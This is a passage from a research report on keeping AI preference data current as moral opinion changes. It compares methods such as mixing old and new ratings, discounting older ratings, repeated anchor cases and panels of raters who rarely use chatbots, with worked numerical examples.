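Researchers can also trace moral change in text without building a chatbot. One method uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A researcher makes separate embeddings for each decade and checks whether a word such as "slavery" moves towards words like "cruel" or words like "good". *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie et al., 2019) applies this approach to concepts including slavery and democracy. The method needs far less text than training a chatbot and avoids contamination from a modern starting model. But it measures the contexts in which a word appears, and a decade of fierce argument over slavery puts "slavery" near words of both praise and blame.

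*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) applies a similar idea to recent online discussion. Its builders scored 500 comments about sexuality from each month between 2007 and 2023, using three programs that detect positive or negative feeling, and compared the yearly averages with national opinion. These scores are an imperfect measure of moral judgment, since an angry comment may be attacking gay people or those who mistreat them. Online arguments also differ from everyday speech. Between 49 and 74 per cent of the corpus's posts about social groups contain moral language, compared with estimates of 2 to 5 per cent for everyday talk and personal posts, though ISAAC defines moral language more broadly.

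Fiction can also distort the record of moral attitudes. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) had AI agents answer survey questions, including whether men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, as characters from American films of 1990 to 2019. The gender gaps in their answers were larger than those among real Americans from the same years. A model that learned the direction of moral change largely from novels could exaggerate them too.

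### Forecasting from arguments

All these methods describe past opinion. Knowing why opinion changes helps to forecast it. Pontus Strimling and three colleagues proposed an explanation in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019). They start from a finding in moral psychology that liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about harm or fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, so over time opinion should drift towards whichever position has the better arguments of this kind.

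To see how such a drift works, suppose that each year 6 per cent of a position's opponents hear an argument that wins them over, and 2 per cent of its supporters hear one that makes them leave. If support starts at 30 per cent, it gains 4.2 points and loses 0.6 in the first year. The gains shrink as fewer opponents remain, and support settles at 6 / (6 + 2), or 75 per cent. Unlike a straight line, this forecast levels off. It can also predict a rise on a question where opinion has not yet begun to move, which ProgressGym's extrapolation cannot do.

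Strimling and colleagues tested the theory on 44 years of American polling about 74 moral issues. Positions more strongly linked to harm and fairness than their opposites gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage gained it faster.

The forecast is attractive to a developer because it needs judgments about arguments, not a long series of ratings. On the daughter's question, a developer would ask people which reasons support each answer. Her exhaustion and her brothers' failure to help support answer A on grounds of harm and fairness. Neglect of her father supports answer B on grounds of harm, and respect for parents supports it on grounds of authority. The theory alone doesn't settle whether A has the advantage, because that depends on how heavily people weigh the father's suffering.

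The Americans who matched arguments to positions did so after most of the opinion change had happened, and they may have known the winning side's arguments better because it had won, which could bias the evidence for the theory. The theory also does not easily explain the fall in acceptance of gay relations after 2022, because the arguments from harm and fairness had not obviously changed. Chatbots could make the forecast wrong too. The theory assumes that people meet arguments roughly in proportion to their appeal, and a widely used chatbot that keeps presenting one side's arguments would change which arguments people hear.

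To test any of these methods fairly, a researcher would make forecasts from records up to some date and compare them with later opinion surveys. Polls taken since 2019 could test Strimling and colleagues' theory. For historical models, Yakura and colleagues suggest a "century ladder", a family of models whose texts end at successive dates between 1900 and 2000, and Ranke-4B already covers a few of those dates. A researcher could use the models whose texts end by 1960 to forecast later opinion, then check the forecasts against the General Social Survey, which began in 1972.

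## Combining old data with new ratings

Suppose 40 per cent of raters approved of some act in the frozen data and 58 per cent approve in the refreshed data. The 18-point rise is moral change plus AI influence, but the two datasets alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed. Moral change could account for all 18 points, or for 12 points with AI influence accounting for the other 6.

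If AI influence accounts for 6 points of the rise from 40 to 58 per cent approval, 52 per cent would approve today without it, which is the target for natural-shift reward. A developer who gives frozen data a weight of w gets w × 40 + (1 − w) × 58, which equals 52 when w is one third. In general, the right weight is AI influence divided by the whole gap. Equal weights give 49 per cent, and since training pushes a model towards the majority's answer, the model would learn to disapprove even though 52 per cent would approve without AI influence.

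Chatbots can also lower approval if they keep repeating an older view and slow a change in opinion. If they lower it by 6 points, 64 per cent would approve without AI. No mixture of old data and new ratings reaches that figure, because every mixture lies between 40 and 58 per cent. The developer would need another source, such as a forecast from the historical trend.

The right weight on the old data also differs between questions. It is 1 where chatbots caused the whole gap between old and new ratings and 0 where they caused none of it, so a single weight for a whole dataset is right only if chatbots caused the same share of the gap on every question.

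### Keeping the old data and adding to it

The simplest rule is to keep every round of data and train on all of it. The evidence for it comes from research on model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model writing stories for the next. Errors grew with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the original ones.

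They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If each round's data replace the last round's, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times as large, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times as large with replacement and 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Accumulation helps because round n supplies only 1/n of the data, so its random errors have little effect. The original proof covered only the average error, and *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthened it by showing that the error stays bounded with probability one.

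However, a bounded error may not keep shrinking. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that if even a small fixed share of the training data is low-quality model output, adding more data eventually stops reducing the error.

These results carry over to opinions only in part. The proofs assume that the true answer is fixed and that random errors cancel, but moral change shifts the true answer and AI influence pushes many raters in the same direction. In the opening example, suppose the developer adds new rounds of ratings, each the same size as the frozen data, and each finds 58 per cent approval. The combined data average 49 per cent after one new round, 52 after two and 56 after nine, so the average reaches the right answer in the second round and then rises past it. If opinion were instead climbing steadily with no AI influence, the average would always lag behind current opinion by half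 the total change.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem of refreshed data more closely. In its model, users pick their favourite outputs, the developer retrains on those picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. With no other data, whichever kind of output starts with a sufficient advantage takes over. When an image generator's users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats took over. Mixing in 90 per cent ordinary photographs each round kept all ten kinds of image close to equal in both cases.

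The proof requires much more old data than the experiment did. It guarantees a single stable outcome only if the share of user-picked data stays below a limit that depends on how sharply users choose. The limit is one sixth even when users choose almost at random, and it falls to about 0.3 per cent at a choice sharpness of 1 (the experiment used 5). Wei and colleagues say these limits come from worst-case assumptions.

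Choosing the old data carefully reduced the amount needed. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rarer kinds of image to remain at least 8 per cent of the output. All four fell short with half the data drawn evenly from all ten kinds, but met the target with one third of the data chosen to favour the rarer kinds. A developer might likewise keep old comparisons mainly where chatbots lean away from a view that many people held.

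But a stable outcome can still be the wrong one. In this model, only the AI changes people's tastes, which end up matching the AI's average output. If that output came mostly from 2019 ratings, the arrangement would prevent a runaway loop but create the other kind of value lock-in, with users drifting back towards the opinions of 2019.

Other companies' models also matter. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that two models training partly on each other's output reach a stable state if each gets enough real data. But adding more human-picked data to one model can leave it less aligned with its own users in the long run.

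### Discounting older ratings

Developers can instead let each rating lose weight as it ages. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO, the method that trains directly on preference pairs, so that each pair's penalty is multiplied by

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the time step when the rater chose, T is the current step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest ratings have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, the value in most of their language-model tests, a rating's weight halves about every 13 or 14 steps. At that rate, 100 steps of ratings together have about the same weight as 20 steps of new ones.

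The method needs little more than a date on each rating, and it adds almost no compute to training. Son and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using preference data that they altered to drift over time. One test gradually shifted survey answers on global issues from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted model predicted the final preferences more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. When preferences changed suddenly and late, so that few ratings reflected the new ones, the advantage reached about 20 percentage points. With no drift, the two methods did equally well.

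The theory has two requirements that moral data rarely meet. Every time step must contain some ratings, but the big moral datasets come from a few years before 2022, with long gaps afterwards. The developer must also know an upper limit on how far preferences have drifted, because the best γ depends on it:

γ = 1 − √(B / dT)

B is the limit on total drift and d is the number of features the model uses. Drift caused by chatbots counts towards B like any other drift. The more chatbots change raters' judgments, the lower γ becomes, and the more weight the method gives to the influenced ratings.

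Discounting therefore corrects for moral change but not for AI influence. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons from 2019 and 42,000 from 2026, and sets γ at 0.8 a year. Each old rating then has a weight of 0.21, and together they make up a third of the total weight, which happens to give the correct estimate of 52 per cent. A year later the developer adds another 42,000 comparisons, again with 58 per cent approval. The old ratings' share drops to 18 per cent and the estimate rises to about 55 per cent, although nobody's opinion has changed.

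Keswani and colleagues point out that reweighting suits people whose views have really changed, while methods that tolerate noise are better for people who answer inconsistently. Discounting old answers at the same rate on every question would also throw away good evidence about cruelty to animals in order to keep up with changing opinion on gay relations.

### Re-rating the same cases

Exam boards face a similar problem, because markers can become stricter or more lenient without noticing. In England, senior examiners agree marks for some answers in advance, and the boards mix these answers, called "seeds", at random into each marker's work. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exam regulator Ofqual, a marker who strays too far from the agreed marks may have to stop and retrain. Seeds typically make up about 5 per cent of a marker's load (Ofqual, *Marking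 consistency metrics*, 2016).

The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compares markers' scores across years. In 2020, it had markers rescore reading answers that nine-year-olds had written for the 2012 test, and NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* lists how often the two scores matched. Under the rule in NCES's *t statistics*, the supervisor divides the average difference between new and old scores by its standard error. If the result falls outside −1.5 to 1.5, scoring stops until the trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy. When many answers are compared, the rule flags about 15 per cent of the items on which scoring has not changed.

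A developer could do the same with a fixed set of moral cases, called anchors, which raters judge again in every round. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 per cent of the time within days, which can serve as the noise level. Suppose the same raters judge the anchors each time and 12 per cent of answers switch for no lasting reason, some in each direction. A net shift of 1.6 points would then set off the NCES alarm with 1,000 repeated answers, while 100 answers would require a shift of 5.2 points.

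The choice of anchors can make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose 70 per cent of people favour the same answer in each of 1,000 cases, and five raters judge each one. By chance, all five will pick that answer in about 168 cases. A developer who chose those 168 as clear-cut anchors would see support fall from 100 to about 70 per cent in the next round, though nobody had changed their mind. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found the same kind of error in simulated exam marking. The usual test raised far too many false alarms when equal numbers of old answers were drawn from each score level. Their remedy is to compare the new scores with a second set of scores from the original period. Scruples has at least five raters for each pair of actions, so a developer could select pairs using some raters' choices and compare the new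 ratings with the other raters' choices.

Even well-chosen anchors measure only the total shift in ratings, which combines moral change with AI influence. An exam answer from 2012 deserves the same mark in 2020, so any difference comes from the markers. But the best judgment of what a daughter owes her father may itself have changed over that time. Anchors therefore work most like exam seeds on settled questions. If approval of torturing a cat in secret rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the developer should suspect careless raters or a change in wording before a change in morals.

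Comparing many anchors may help to isolate AI influence. Suppose chatbots favour answer A in half of them and answer B in the other half. If raters have moved 9 points towards A in the first half and 3 points towards B in the second, a general movement of 3 points towards A and a pull of 6 points towards the chatbots' side would explain both. This assumes that, without chatbots, opinion would have moved equally in both halves. Korean opinion on family duties was already moving in the individualist direction that chatbots favour, so on such questions the method would count moral change as AI influence.

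### Raters who rarely use AI

People who don't use chatbots could supply a more direct comparison. In February 2026, 51 per cent of American adults said they never used chatbots, including 34 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 and 77 per cent of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots*. Given the age make-up of the adult population, about six in ten non-users are 50 or older.

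The size of this group depends on the survey question. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May that 65 per cent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. People who avoid chatbots may still read AI writing. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of adults read AI summaries in search results, so at most 40 per cent can have avoided both.

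Non-users are also a self-selected group. Sixty per cent of them gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and most did not expect to try one in the next year, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026). Their moral views may have differed from those of users before chatbots existed, so it is better to compare how much each group's views have changed.

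Suppose users and non-users each make up half the population. Before chatbots, 46 per cent of the people who later became users approved of the act, as did 34 per cent of the rest. Now 70 per cent of users and 46 per cent of non-users approve. Overall approval has risen from 40 to 58 per cent, as in the opening example, but users moved 24 points and non-users 12. If both groups would have moved equally without chatbots, AI added 12 points among users, or 6 across the population. Overall approval without AI would then have been 52 per cent, which could not be calculated from the two datasets.

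The estimate needs a lot of ratings. With 1,000 ratings in each group at each date, the margin of error on the 6 points is about 3 points either way. Current opinion without AI could lie between 49 and 55 per cent, so it would be unclear which answer the majority holds.

Indirect influence would also distort the calculation. If non-users had picked up 4 of their 12 points from friends who use chatbots or from search summaries, the true AI influence would be 10 points and opinion without it would be 48 per cent. If users are younger and their views were changing faster anyway, the calculation would overstate AI influence instead. The old figures for each group are also hard to find. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually don't record what raters had seen beforehand. A developer might have to use old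 opinion surveys, matched to current users and non-users by age and education.

### Frozen data as an alarm

A developer could also train only on refreshed ratings and keep the frozen data as a test. If the new model's answers to a question differ from the old majority by more than a set limit, people review that question before the model's release. This method is cheap and avoids choosing a mixing weight, but it only identifies questions to review and doesn't produce a corrected figure.

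The limit determines how many questions go to reviewers. The NCES rule, with a limit of 1.5, would flag about 150 of every 1,000 questions on which nothing had changed. A limit of 3 would flag about three, but would miss many small shifts. The baseline must also stay fixed. If opinion drifts 2 points a year and the limit is 5 points, a comparison with the original data flags the drift in the third year, but a comparison with the previous year never does.

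Review does not remove the original difficulty, because the reviewers may use chatbots too. Exam boards usually discuss the answers or retrain the markers, but doing this with raters would defeat the purpose if it taught them to reproduce the judgments of 2019. A developer also cannot keep adjusting the model until it passes, because that would make the frozen data a training target again. Many of the old datasets are public, so a base model may already have learned their answers from the web.

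### Principles with stated reasons

Developers can also train models on written principles, which people can revise without collecting new ratings. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It replaced a list of standalone principles and mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, it generally gives priority to not undermining human oversight, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A reliable way to check a model's values would therefore be a reason to revise that priority.

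A reward model stores a preference for answer A as a gap of 0.85, without reasons. A principle could instead state that the daughter should weigh her father's need for care against the harm to her own life, because both matter. If good care homes became affordable, the same principle would support a different answer. If the public came to reject the principle, its writers could change a sentence, and outsiders could see the change and argue with the reasons. Principles can also guide the example answers used in fine-tuning, the stage where Bhatia and colleagues found that models acquired most of their positions.

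The main weakness is that a few people at one company decide what the principles are. They may use chatbots as much as raters do, and Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude to comment on its draft, so the principles can be part of the feedback loop too. General wording also leaves gaps. If a principle requires weighing two people's interests without specifying how much each counts, the model will take the weights from the rest of its training.

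### Which methods have faced moral judgments

Most of the evidence comes from outside morality, and some of the methods have only an analogy behind them.

| Method | Where the evidence comes from | Test on moral judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding new data to old | Stories, images, molecules and news text | None in these studies |
| Discounting older ratings | Simulated drift in preferences | Partial: survey opinions with invented dates |
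| Repeated anchor cases | Exam marking | Partial: the kidney study measured noise over days |
| Low-exposure panels | Surveys of who uses AI | None in these surveys |
| Frozen data as an alarm | Exam marking | None in these sources |
| Written principles | Use in training commercial models | Not as a way to follow moral change |

The kidney study is the only one of these that asked real people the same moral questions on different dates.

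### A schedule for three kinds of issue

The methods can make up for each other's weaknesses if a developer treats issues differently according to how fast opinion changes. For example, the developer could use existing polls to classify an issue as fast-moving when the highest and lowest of its last five yearly results differ by more than 10 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large in polls of Gallup's size.

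| | Fast-moving | Slow-moving | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Must the daughter take her father in? | May someone torture a cat in secret? | May she leave him with an AI companion in the evenings? |
| Ratings from before chatbots | Use as an alarm, and in training only with a measured weight | Train on them at full weight | None |
| New ratings for each question | 1,000 from chatbot users and 1,000 from non-users every year | 1,000 every four years, as anchors | 1,000 from each group, twice in the first year |
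| What triggers a review | The majority answer changes | Opinion shifts by more than 5 points | The two rounds or the two groups disagree |

For a fast-moving issue like the opening example, the panel's estimate of 3 to 9 points of AI influence would give the frozen data a weight between one sixth and one half. Approval would then range from 55 down to 49 per cent. Since either side could hold the majority, the model should set out both views until another round of ratings narrows the range.

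A slow-moving issue needs much less attention. If its anchors shift, the developer checks whether the wording, the raters or copied answers explain the shift. If they don't, the developer moves the issue to the fast-moving group. A new issue has no baseline, so the developer starts with a written principle and its reasons, and stores the first ratings with their dates and each rater's chatbot use. Those ratings already contain some AI influence, but they will be the oldest data available on the question.

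With ten fast-moving questions, 40 slow-moving ones and five new ones, this comes to 50,000 ratings a year. At a minute each and the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, paying the raters would cost about $10,000. Finding non-users would cost extra, since many are over 65 and few are likely to be on the websites where developers usually recruit.

Issues will also move between groups. Gallup found the same acceptance of gambling in 2001 and 2025, so a comparison with the oldest data would have shown no change. But acceptance fell 14 points between 2022 and 2026, and the polling rule would have moved gambling to yearly ratings.
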